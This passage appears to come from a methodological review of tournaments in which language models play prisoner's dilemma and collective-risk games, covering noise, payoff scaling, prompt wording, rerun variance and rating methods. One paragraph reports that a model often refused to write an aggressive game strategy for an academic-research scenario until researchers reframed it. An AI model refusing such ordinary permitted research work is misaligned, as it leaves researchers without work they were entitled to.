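In Zúñiga Bolívar's second study, the noisy games used their own "noise-aware" strategies, and a correction to his first study also mentions noise-aware sets. Willis and colleagues do not state whether their noisy games used new strategies, but they probably did, since Zúñiga Bolívar took over their protocol and code. Comparisons between noisy and noiseless runs therefore combine the effect of the errors with the effect of a different prompt.

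A small model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the aggressors always defect and that all the other players use either Tit for Tat or Generous Tit for Tat with one-third forgiveness. In matches of 1,000 rounds, the fixation formula gives these chances of an aggressive takeover:

| Strategy of the other players | Start | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 4 aggressors of 12 | 1% | 17% |
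| Tit for Tat | 8 aggressors of 12 | 20% | 54% |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 4 aggressors of 12 | 32% | 46% |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 8 aggressors of 12 | 75% | 83% |

With Tit for Tat, noise alone moves the rates towards the baseline but not past it. Switching to the generous version has a larger effect, even without noise. The aggressors pass the baseline from both starts only when generosity and noise are combined. Qwen's noiseless rates of 1% and 19% are almost exactly those in the Tit for Tat rows, and its noisy rates of 44% and 77% are close to those of the generous players under noise. Qwen may have written more forgiving strategies when told to expect errors, which would have protected cooperation among the cooperators but also helped the defectors.

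This would make the masking explanation partly right for these cases, but the effect would come from how the model writes the strategies. A finished program reacts to a given history in the same way whether or not flips are possible, so it cannot become less sure of its opponent's intentions. Only the model writing it can allow for accidents. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which agents that cannot conceive of an accident retaliate too much. This may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned only 2.07 from each other. Too much retaliation raises the aggressive takeover rate by narrowing the payoff gap, and too little raises it by giving aggressors an advantage.

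Playing each published set of strategies both with and without flips would separate the effect of the errors from that of the rewriting.

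## Do the payoff values matter?

Axelrod, Payne and Alloui-Cros, Willis and colleagues (2025) and Zúñiga Bolívar all ran their prisoner's dilemma tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so their results are untested at other values. Changing the relative sizes of the gaps between the payoffs creates a different game. Adding the same number to all four payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the game unchanged but can still change which players survive. The payoffs also appear in a language model's prompt, so changing them may change how it plays.

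### Changing the proportions

Two ratios describe everything about a prisoner's dilemma that shifting or rescaling the payoffs cannot alter:

a = (T − R)/(R − P)

b = (P − S)/(R − P)

The ratio a measures what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and b measures what it loses by cooperating with a defector. Both are divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the usual payoffs, a = 1 and b = 0.5.

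In these terms, Grim Trigger sustains cooperation if 1 − p ≥ a/(1 + a), and Tit for Tat also needs 1 − p ≥ a/(1 + b). The share of Tit for Tat players needed to outscore always defect is b/(1/p − 1 + b − a). The table applies these formulas to payoffs from several studies and to one invented example, in which T rises from 5 to 5.9.

| T, R, P, S | a | b | Grim Trigger works up to | Tit for Tat works up to | Share of Tit for Tat needed at p = 10% |
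|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 (usual) | 1 | 0.5 | p = 50% | p = 33% | 5.9% |
| 5.9, 3, 1, 0 (example) | 1.45 | 0.5 | p = 41% | p = 3.3% | 6.2% |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 (Affonso, "mild") | 1 | 2 | p = 50% | p = 50% | 20% |
| 10, 8, 5, 0 (Akata and colleagues) | 0.67 | 1.67 | p = 60% | p = 60% | 16.7% |
| 100, 65, 35, 10 (Zheng and colleagues) | 1.17 | 0.83 | p = 46% | p = 36% | 9.6% |
| 37, 30, 17, 0 (Anwar and Georgalos) | 0.54 | 1.31 | p = 65% | p = 65% | 13.4% |

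Raising T from 5 to 5.9 hardly affects the share that Tit for Tat needs, but it nearly removes Tit for Tat's protection against a player who defects every other round. At p = 10%, that player would earn 31.1 points against Tit for Tat, more than the 30 from steady cooperation. It would earn 26.3 with T = 5.

T must stay below 6, because 2R must exceed T + S and the two are equal at T = 6. Affonso used T = 5, 6 and 7 with the other payoffs unchanged, so his versions with T = 6 and T = 7 fail this condition. At T = 7, players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points per round, but with a cooperation rate of 50% they would look less cooperative than a pair that always cooperates and earns 3. His published rates pool all three versions with six other games, so we cannot tell from them how the models responded to T.

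The mild version is not clearly easier for cooperators. It halves the gain from exploiting a cooperator, from 2 points to 1, but also halves the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. An exploited player loses twice as many points as before, and Tit for Tat needs more than three times its previous share of players to outscore always defect.

Changing the payoffs can also change who wins a round robin, even if every program plays exactly as before. In the small example with two Tit for Tat players, one always-defect player and one always-cooperate player, Tit for Tat beat always defect by 99 points to 88. Tit for Tat would still win at T = 5.9, by 99 to 98.8, but would lose at T = 6, by 99 to 100.

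Kretz (2011), in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same sensitivity in a far larger field. He entered every deterministic strategy with a given memory, up to the opponent's last three moves and the player's own last two. Different payoff matrices produced different winners, even when the matrices agreed on whether 2R exceeds T + S and whether T + S equals P + R. He advises checking conclusions with another matrix when modelling a real situation whose payoffs are unknown. Pal and colleagues also varied the payoffs in their round robins, which Claude Sonnet 4's strategy mostly won, but these are a mild test because no strategy in the field always defected.

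One can also re-score the 2025 strategy-writing matches, because Willis and colleagues published both cooperation rates and payoffs, from which one can calculate how often each outcome occurred. When ChatGPT-4o's default aggressive strategies met its cooperative ones, the aggressor exploited its opponent in about 24% of rounds and was exploited in about 14%. Both cooperated in 12% and both defected in 50%.

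If every move stayed the same and T rose to 5.9, the aggressors' tipping point under the replicator equation would fall from 76% of the population to roughly 64%. Their chance of taking over under the fixation formula would rise from 21% to 28% when they start as four of 12, and from 61% to 68% when they start as eight. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded. Keeping the moves fixed is reasonable for ChatGPT-4o, whose strategies do not compare running scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies often do, so they could play differently under new payoffs. Either model might also write different strategies if the prompt stated a different T.

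### Adding a constant or changing the scale

Adding the same number to every payoff does not change how strategies compare, so the equilibria stay the same, as do the rankings in a round robin where everyone plays the same number of rounds. The replicator equation does not change either, because it depends on the difference between a strategy's score and the average.

Adding a constant to every payoff changes the Moran process, because the process copies players in proportion to their scores. A player with 3 points is 50% more likely to be copied than a player with 2, but if both gain 10 points, the first is only 8% more likely to be copied. Adding c points per round has the same effect as lowering the selection strength ε from 1 to 1/(1 + c). The table applies the fixation formula to the ChatGPT-4o default payoffs.

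| Change to every payoff | Resulting T, R, P, S | Aggressors take over from 4 of 12 | From 8 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1 | 4, 2, 0, −1 | 14% | 59% |
| None | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 21% | 61% |
| Add 1 | 6, 4, 2, 1 | 24% | 62% |
| Add 10 | 15, 13, 11, 10 | 31% | 65% |
| Neutral baseline | | 33% | 67% |

The game is the same in every row, but the aggressors' chance of taking over from an equal start more than doubles between the first row and the fourth. The takeover rates in the strategy-writing studies depend partly on setting the sucker's payoff at 0, which is a convention.

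The rule that Payne and Alloui-Cros used is even more sensitive, because a group of two grows only if it beats the mean by 12%. In the first phase of their 75% run, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an estimated 3.6 points per move when the mean was about 2.5. If every payoff had been 10 points higher, the same play would have put Gemini only about 9% above the mean. Every group would have stayed at two players, whereas the actual run ended with 16 Gemini players.

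Multiplying every payoff has the opposite pattern of effects:

| | Add a constant | Multiply by a number above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibria and thresholds | No change | No change |
| Round-robin ranks | No change | No change |
| Replicator equation | No change | Same path, faster |
| Moran process | Weaker selection | No change |
| Squared relative score | Weaker selection | No change |
| Fermi rule | No change | Stronger selection |

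In their 2026 group games, Willis and colleagues rescale each user's total so that 0 is the lowest a user could earn and 1 the highest, then apply the Fermi rule to the rescaled totals. Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by a positive constant, would therefore leave the copying probabilities unchanged.

### Do models respond to the size of the numbers?

*FAIRGAME* is a software framework for having language models play standard games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extended it with a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs can be multiplied by any factor. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) then used it for a large test. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation and tells the model to minimise its total penalty in a game announced to last ten rounds. The penalties are 0 for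 a defector facing a cooperator, 2 each for two cooperators, 6 each for two defectors, and 10 for a cooperator facing a defector.

The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Each of five models played copies of itself in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. One line in the prompt described each player as cooperative or selfish. Each model played 200 games at each scale, for 10,000 games in all. If only the incentives mattered, the cooperation rates would be the same in every column.

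| Cooperation rate | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 | Lowest and highest of all ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 38% | 45% | 44% | 41% | 40% | 37%, 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 54% | 58% | 63% | 66% | 65% | 44%, 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 69% | 77% | 75% | 73% | 68% | 68%, 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 49% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 41% | 40%, 49% |
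| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 44% | 81% | 88% | 65% | 87% | 27%, 91% |

Every model's rates vary across the ten columns by more than chance would explain, but some vary much more than others. Given the sampling error in each of Claude's rates, chance alone would produce a range of about 5 points, so most of its 8-point range may be noise. Grok's range is 64 points, which is too wide to be mostly noise.

Grok's rate does not rise steadily, either. It falls from 82% to 63% when the scaling factor rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and falls again at 100. This looks more like sensitivity to particular numbers than a judgement that higher stakes call for more cooperation. Most of the larger shifts occur at small scales, where the prompt contains decimals such as 0.02. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including how models represent fractions and the parts of the prompt that do not scale, such as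 the interrogation story, but their design cannot separate these causes.

Averaging the five models hides much of the effect of payoff scale. The average cooperation rate varies by 15 points across the scales, while the typical model varies by 25, because some models cooperate more at scales where others cooperate less. The range also depends on the prompt language, and was largest in English for four of the five models. The languages are not perfectly comparable, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward.

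The payoff scale also changed how models responded to being called selfish or cooperative. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, by about 21 and 22 percentage points. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when called selfish at every scale. Across all scales, Qwen cooperated 80% of the time when called selfish and 7% when called cooperative. The researchers think the most likely explanation is the prompt's story, in which "cooperative" could mean cooperating with the interrogator. A prompt about points would avoid that confusion, but in tournaments that compare attitudes, the same word may still have a different effect under different payoffs.

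In a tournament that lets models choose each move and then copies players by the Fermi rule, the two effects of scale could pull in opposite directions. Han and colleagues applied that rule to four fixed strategies in a population of 100, with the same payoffs. Larger payoffs strengthened selection until always defect nearly took over. In the games the models actually played, the share of players who never cooperated fell from 21% at the smallest scale to 9% at the largest. (These shares include a sixth model that the paper reports in its supplement.)

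### Do models respond to changes in risk?

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested the reverse case, in which the best choice changes but the rules and payoff sizes stay the same. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of 120, everyone loses all remaining savings with a stated probability, the risk. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − risk) on average, so reaching the target leaves the group better off only when the risk is above 50%.

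The five models were the same as in the payoff-scaling test, except that GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.4 Nano. Copies of one model played ten games together at each of 11 risk levels from 0 to 100%. The usual prompt calls the pool a climate account and does not state the player's goal. In a second version, the researchers used neutral wording and told each model that only its own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution per player.

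| Prompt and risk | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Qwen | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, 0% | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| Usual, average of 10% and 90% | 20.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 18.4 | 35.1 |
| Goal stated, 0% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |
| Goal stated, 10% | 19.8 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 36.7 |
| Goal stated, 90% | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 38.7 |

With the usual prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk, although they then lost every unit they gave and helped nobody. Stating the goal in the prompt stopped most of these contributions. Replacing the climate language with neutral wording, without stating the goal, did not, so the climate language was not the main cause. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from a small amount at 10% risk to its full share at 90%, and only when the prompt stated the goal. In the original experiment with these rules,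 people reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

A very cautious player might reasonably give up 20 units to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything, so steady contributions across positive risk levels do not prove that a model ignores the stakes. Misunderstanding the stakes probably does not explain this pattern for three of the models. In separate calls, the researchers asked whether contributing 2 units every round and reaching the target paid more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but the contributions of the players who answered barely changed.

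## How can a stable result be told from an artefact of the set-up?

In the collective risk game, most models changed their contributions when the prompt stated their goal, although the rules stayed the same. Tournament rankings can change for similar reasons, or simply from one run to the next. A ranking deserves more trust if it stays the same in a repeat run, with a new set of written strategies, with a reworded prompt and against different opponents. Most studies include only one or two of these tests.

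### Repeating a whole tournament

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their seven tournaments once, but two of the seven happen to start in the same way. The standard run and the run with a Random player put back both began with the newer pair of models, a 10% termination probability and two copies each of the same 12 strategies. Any difference after the first phase is therefore almost entirely chance. (The extra Random player could account for one place out of 24.)

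After that phase, only the Bayesian strategy had grown in the standard run, from two players to four, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash had grown in the other, from two to three. When every group starts with two copies, the selection rule cannot enlarge one group without enlarging any that scored higher, so the group that grew must have scored best. Luck in this early phase may therefore explain much of the gap between the two runs' final counts of Bayesian players, seven and four.

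Random match lengths are one source of this luck. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that the older Gemini model cooperated slightly less against Grim Trigger than the newer one but scored more, 24.6 points per match to 21.9. They attribute this to the random lengths, which is plausible. At a 10% termination probability, match length has a standard deviation of about eight rounds. The newer model played only 20 of these matches, so their average length could easily be off by nearly two rounds, or about four points.

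Tit for Tat won Axelrod's second tournament but lost more than a third of the reruns by Knight and colleagues, so a single run can easily produce a different winner. Rerunning old programs takes very little compute, but a move-by-move tournament between language models needs new model calls every time. The seven tournaments took almost 32,000 decisions, so running each 30 times would take about 960,000.

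### Repeating the selection but not the writing

Moran runs need no further calls to a model, so the strategy-writing studies can repeat them easily. If aggressors take over with probability q, the share of takeovers in n runs has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). For q near one half, this is 5 percentage points with the 100 runs that Willis and colleagues used in 2025 and 2.2 with the 500 that Zúñiga Bolívar used. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is larger, about 7 and 3 points respectively.

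One of Zúñiga Bolívar's results reversed when the number of runs increased. With 100 runs, noise seemed to make all-cooperative outcomes more common for Gemini 3.1 Pro's default strategies, but with 500 runs it made them 6 points less common. In the 2025 study, all-cooperative outcomes for ChatGPT-4o's prose strategies also rose with noise, from 38% to 41%. That change is well within the error for 100 runs, and nobody has rechecked it.

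More runs only give a more exact answer about one particular set of 75 strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar says that he did not generate alternative sets, so his conclusions apply to the ones he has. A simple model shows how much another set could matter. Suppose that a model's aggressive strategies always defect. When it writes cooperative or neutral strategies, it produces always cooperate one time in five and Tit for Tat otherwise. Its 50 cooperative and neutral strategies would then include ten that always cooperate, on average, but seven or 13 would be unremarkable, and about one set in five would fall outside even that range. In noiseless matches of 1,000 rounds, the fixation formula gives these results:

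| Strategies that always cooperate, out of 50 | Aggressors take over from 4 of 12 | From 8 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 12% | 51% |
| 13 | 20% | 63% |

All three sets come from the same model and the same prompt. With 500 Moran runs, a researcher would measure each of these rates to within about 2 points, but the measured rate could still be more than 10 points from the model's typical result.

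How much this matters depends on how varied a model's strategies are. Zúñiga Bolívar measured this by sorting the 25 strategies for each attitude into ten bins by cooperation rate and calculating the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share in bin i. Entropy is 0 if all strategies fall in one bin and 2.3 if they spread evenly over all ten. The average over his eight models is 0.40 for the default prompt, 1.01 for the prose prompt and 1.16 for the refine prompt.

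Qwen3-Max's default strategies score 0, so a new set would probably play much like the old one. The refined strategies from GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 1.69, so a new set could play quite differently. The takeover rates for the default prompt are therefore probably more reliable than the others, although two strategies with the same cooperation rate can still respond very differently to an exploiter.

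The only direct evidence of what happens when the set of strategies changes comes from an error in the first version of Zúñiga Bolívar's first paper. The error cut short two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets, leaving 21 strategies for the prose prompt and seven for the refine prompt instead of 75 each. After he generated full sets, the most common outcome for the refine prompt changed from all-neutral to all-cooperative. The correction also explains why his papers give different figures for how many of the 12 combinations of model and prompt most often ended with all-cooperative populations. The first version counted 9 and the corrected version counts 10, but his later paper on Chinese models still uses 9 for comparison.

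### Prompts, personas and translators

Among Zúñiga Bolívar's first four models, the prompt mattered at least as much as the developer, and the rates for all eight of his models are consistent with this. When there is no noise and the population starts with an aggressive majority, differences between the three prompts account for 48% of the variance in aggressive takeovers, and differences between models account for 31%. The rest comes from particular combinations of prompt and model. The shares are almost the same from an equal start, at 47% and 30%.

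The ranking of models also changes with the prompt. Of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressors have the lowest takeover rate with the default prompt (12%) and the second highest with the refine prompt (59%).

Even the choice of story in a prompt can affect whether a model will write a strategy. Willis and colleagues originally included a prose scenario about academic researchers who could share or hide their findings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so they moved the scenario to commercial engineering, and the refusals stopped. The model's published set of aggressive strategies therefore depended on this change of setting.

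For models that play move by move, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* measured the effect of wording more systematically. Each model received a persona describing the strategic character to play. The researchers wrote matching versions of the persona in plain, descriptive and tabular form, and also varied the framing of the game and the presentation of past moves. Two copies of a model then played ten rounds against each other, 30 times for each version. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation rate between any two versions, in percentage points.

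| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the plain persona and 23.0% with the descriptive one. In the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, raising the termination probability from 10% to 25% lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation by only about 8 percentage points. Their prompts contained no persona, so the choice of persona does not affect their results, but it could affect any tournament that assigns characters or attitudes to models.

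The effect of wording also depends on the opponent. When GPT-5.2 played four fixed programs instead of its own copy, switching from plain to descriptive wording changed its cooperation by only 27 points on average. Claude and Gemini were also more sensitive to wording when playing their own copies, probably because a defection by one copy provokes defections by the other. DeepSeek was slightly less sensitive against its own copy. Tests against simple programs can therefore make a model look less sensitive to wording than it would be in a tournament against other models.

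Researchers also choose how to translate strategies into code, which is a choice outside the game. The 2025 study and Zúñiga Bolívar's two studies each did this differently, so a comparison across all ten models mixes three ways of translating strategies.

Zúñiga Bolívar tested the effect of the translator by having DeepSeek V4 re-code eight of the 75 strategies in each set. The most common outcome changed in 5 of 12 combinations, always between all-cooperative and all-neutral, while the aggressive takeover rate moved by at most 4 percentage points. But the 36 published percentages changed by only 1.8 points on average, and repeating 500 Moran runs with the same code would change them by about 2 points. The five reversals may therefore be sampling error in close contests rather than an effect of the translator. The test does not show what would happen if a different model translated all 75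 strategies.

Researchers must also decide what to do with code that fails. Willis and colleagues fixed a bug by hand if the intended behaviour was clear, and otherwise deleted the strategy and generated another. Zúñiga Bolívar generated replacements until he had 25 working strategies per attitude. Replacing failures may leave a set with more simple strategies, because complicated ones can fail in more ways.

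### Varying the settings and the opponents

One way to make a ranking less dependent on the set-up is to run the tournament at many settings and report all the results. For Tit for Tat against always defect, a formula already gives the share of Tit for Tat players needed at every termination probability p, while a tournament at p = 25% tests only one value. Anyone with a published payoff table can also use the fixation formula to calculate takeover rates from all 11 mixed starting populations of 12 players, not just those with four or eight aggressors.

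Researchers can also draw the opponents at random. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) does this with 195 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library. Each trial used a random field of three to 195 strategies in four tournaments: a standard one, one with noise, one with random endings, and one with both. If a strategy does well across many such trials, its rank does not depend on two or three convenient opponents. It still depends on the pool of 195, since fields drawn from a mostly cooperative pool will be mostly cooperative too.

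This approach suits written strategies especially well because they are already code, so mixing the sets from different models and drawing new tournament fields would take only computing time.

### Ratings that ignore copies

Average scores give more weight to opponents that appear more often, so adding copies of an entrant helps entrants that do well against it. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed a rating called Nash averaging that removes this effect.

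Nash averaging treats the results as a game in which two people each choose an entrant, or a random mix of entrants, and try to pick the likelier winner. The Nash equilibrium of this game is a mix that no other choice can beat on average. If there are several, the method uses the most evenly spread one. Each entrant's rating is its average result against that mix.

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so all three have the same average result. If a second copy of C enters, B looks best on average because it now beats two opponents, while A loses to two. The equilibrium still gives A and B a third of the weight each, with the two copies of C sharing the remaining third, so all the ratings stay at zero.

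Balduzzi and colleagues designed the method for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, because both players can do well together. Ranking players by the difference between their scores would make it zero-sum, but the always-defect strategy would then come first against any set of opponents, since it never loses a match.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to games of any kind. If an organiser draws a strategy for each player at random from a joint distribution, that distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium when no player could gain, on average, by committing to one fixed strategy before the draw. A strategy's deviation rating is the average change in score from committing to it, so it is never above zero. Many distributions qualify, so Marris and colleagues choose among them by making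 the highest rating as low as possible, then repeating the step for the remaining strategies. They prove that adding an exact copy of a strategy changes no rating.

The three-strategy tournament with ten-round matches, where adding one entrant changed the winner, shows the difference between a stable result and an artefact of the set-up. Its chosen distribution pairs always defect with always cooperate 60% of the time, with either player equally likely to be the defector, and Tit for Tat with itself 40% of the time. Players who follow the draw average 26.98 points. They would earn 23.66 by committing to always defect or to Tit for Tat, and 20.94 by committing to always cooperate.

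| | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score, one of each | **74** | 60 | 69 |
| Total score, plus a second Tit for Tat | 88 | 90 | **99** |
| Total score, plus a second always cooperate as well | **138** | 120 | 129 |
| Deviation rating in all three fields | −3.32 | −6.04 | −3.32 |

The strategy with the highest total score changes twice across the fields. By deviation rating, always defect and Tit for Tat tie in every field, ahead of always cooperate. The tie is reasonable because which of the two scores more depends only on how many of each opponent are in the field.

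These ratings often produce ties for first place. When Marris and colleagues rated language models on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, four models shared first place because they had different strengths. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was good at generating code, for example, and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising.

The settings still matter under both methods. With a 75% termination probability, always defect earns more than Tit for Tat against each of the three strategies, so it stays ahead however the opponents are weighted. The ratings ignore how many copies of a strategy there are, but they still depend on which strategies are present, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that the method is only as good as the data. In the ten-round example, removing always cooperate raises the ratings of the other two from −3.32 to −0.94. Removing Tit for Tat instead leaves always defect alone in first place.

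Nash averaging can also react sharply to small differences. In one example, Balduzzi and colleagues start with three entrants that beat each other in a cycle and gradually tilt the results in favour of one. All three ratings stay at zero up to a threshold, and then one drops abruptly to −1.5.

A rating method that ignores copies can have drawbacks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that such a method gives evaluators no way to mark some tasks as more important, and that the equilibrium may rest on only a few tasks. Studies of evolving populations are often about the number of copies, and a rating that ignores this number cannot predict what will happen to a population with eight aggressors among 12 players.

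### Which models have researchers tested?

Among large prisoner's dilemma studies, Affonso's, from April 2026, tested the most recent models from the main Western developers: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* came out in October 2026 but tested older models. The collective risk experiments, also from October, included GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer generations, and none of these tournaments includes them.

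Many of the tests use small, cheap models, which may behave quite differently from larger ones by the same developer. In Affonso's data, Anthropic's two Haiku models cooperated 39–40% of the time and its four larger models 69–72%. Payne and Alloui-Cros used only small models from each of the three developers in their evolutionary tournaments.

Models' dispositions also change between generations. Payne and Alloui-Cros described lasting "fingerprints", with Google's models ruthless and OpenAI's trusting. Affonso's results for models of the same generation fit this description, with Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperating 28.5% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 50.3%. The order reversed in their successors, with Gemini 3 Flash at 56.8% and GPT-5 Mini at 6.3%. Zúñiga Bolívar cites a 2024 study of a related game by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which GPT-4o cooperated least, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and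 Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Affonso describes a steady decline in cooperation across OpenAI's generations, but his sequence also moves towards smaller models. It starts with GPT-4o Mini and ends with GPT-5 Nano, which cooperates at a rate of 1.5%, while the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperates at a rate of 48.4%. He also writes that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would face a model that defects 33 times as often, but by his own figures defection rises from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double.

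The full-size GPT-5 does not fit the decline either, since it defected only in the last round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round matches.
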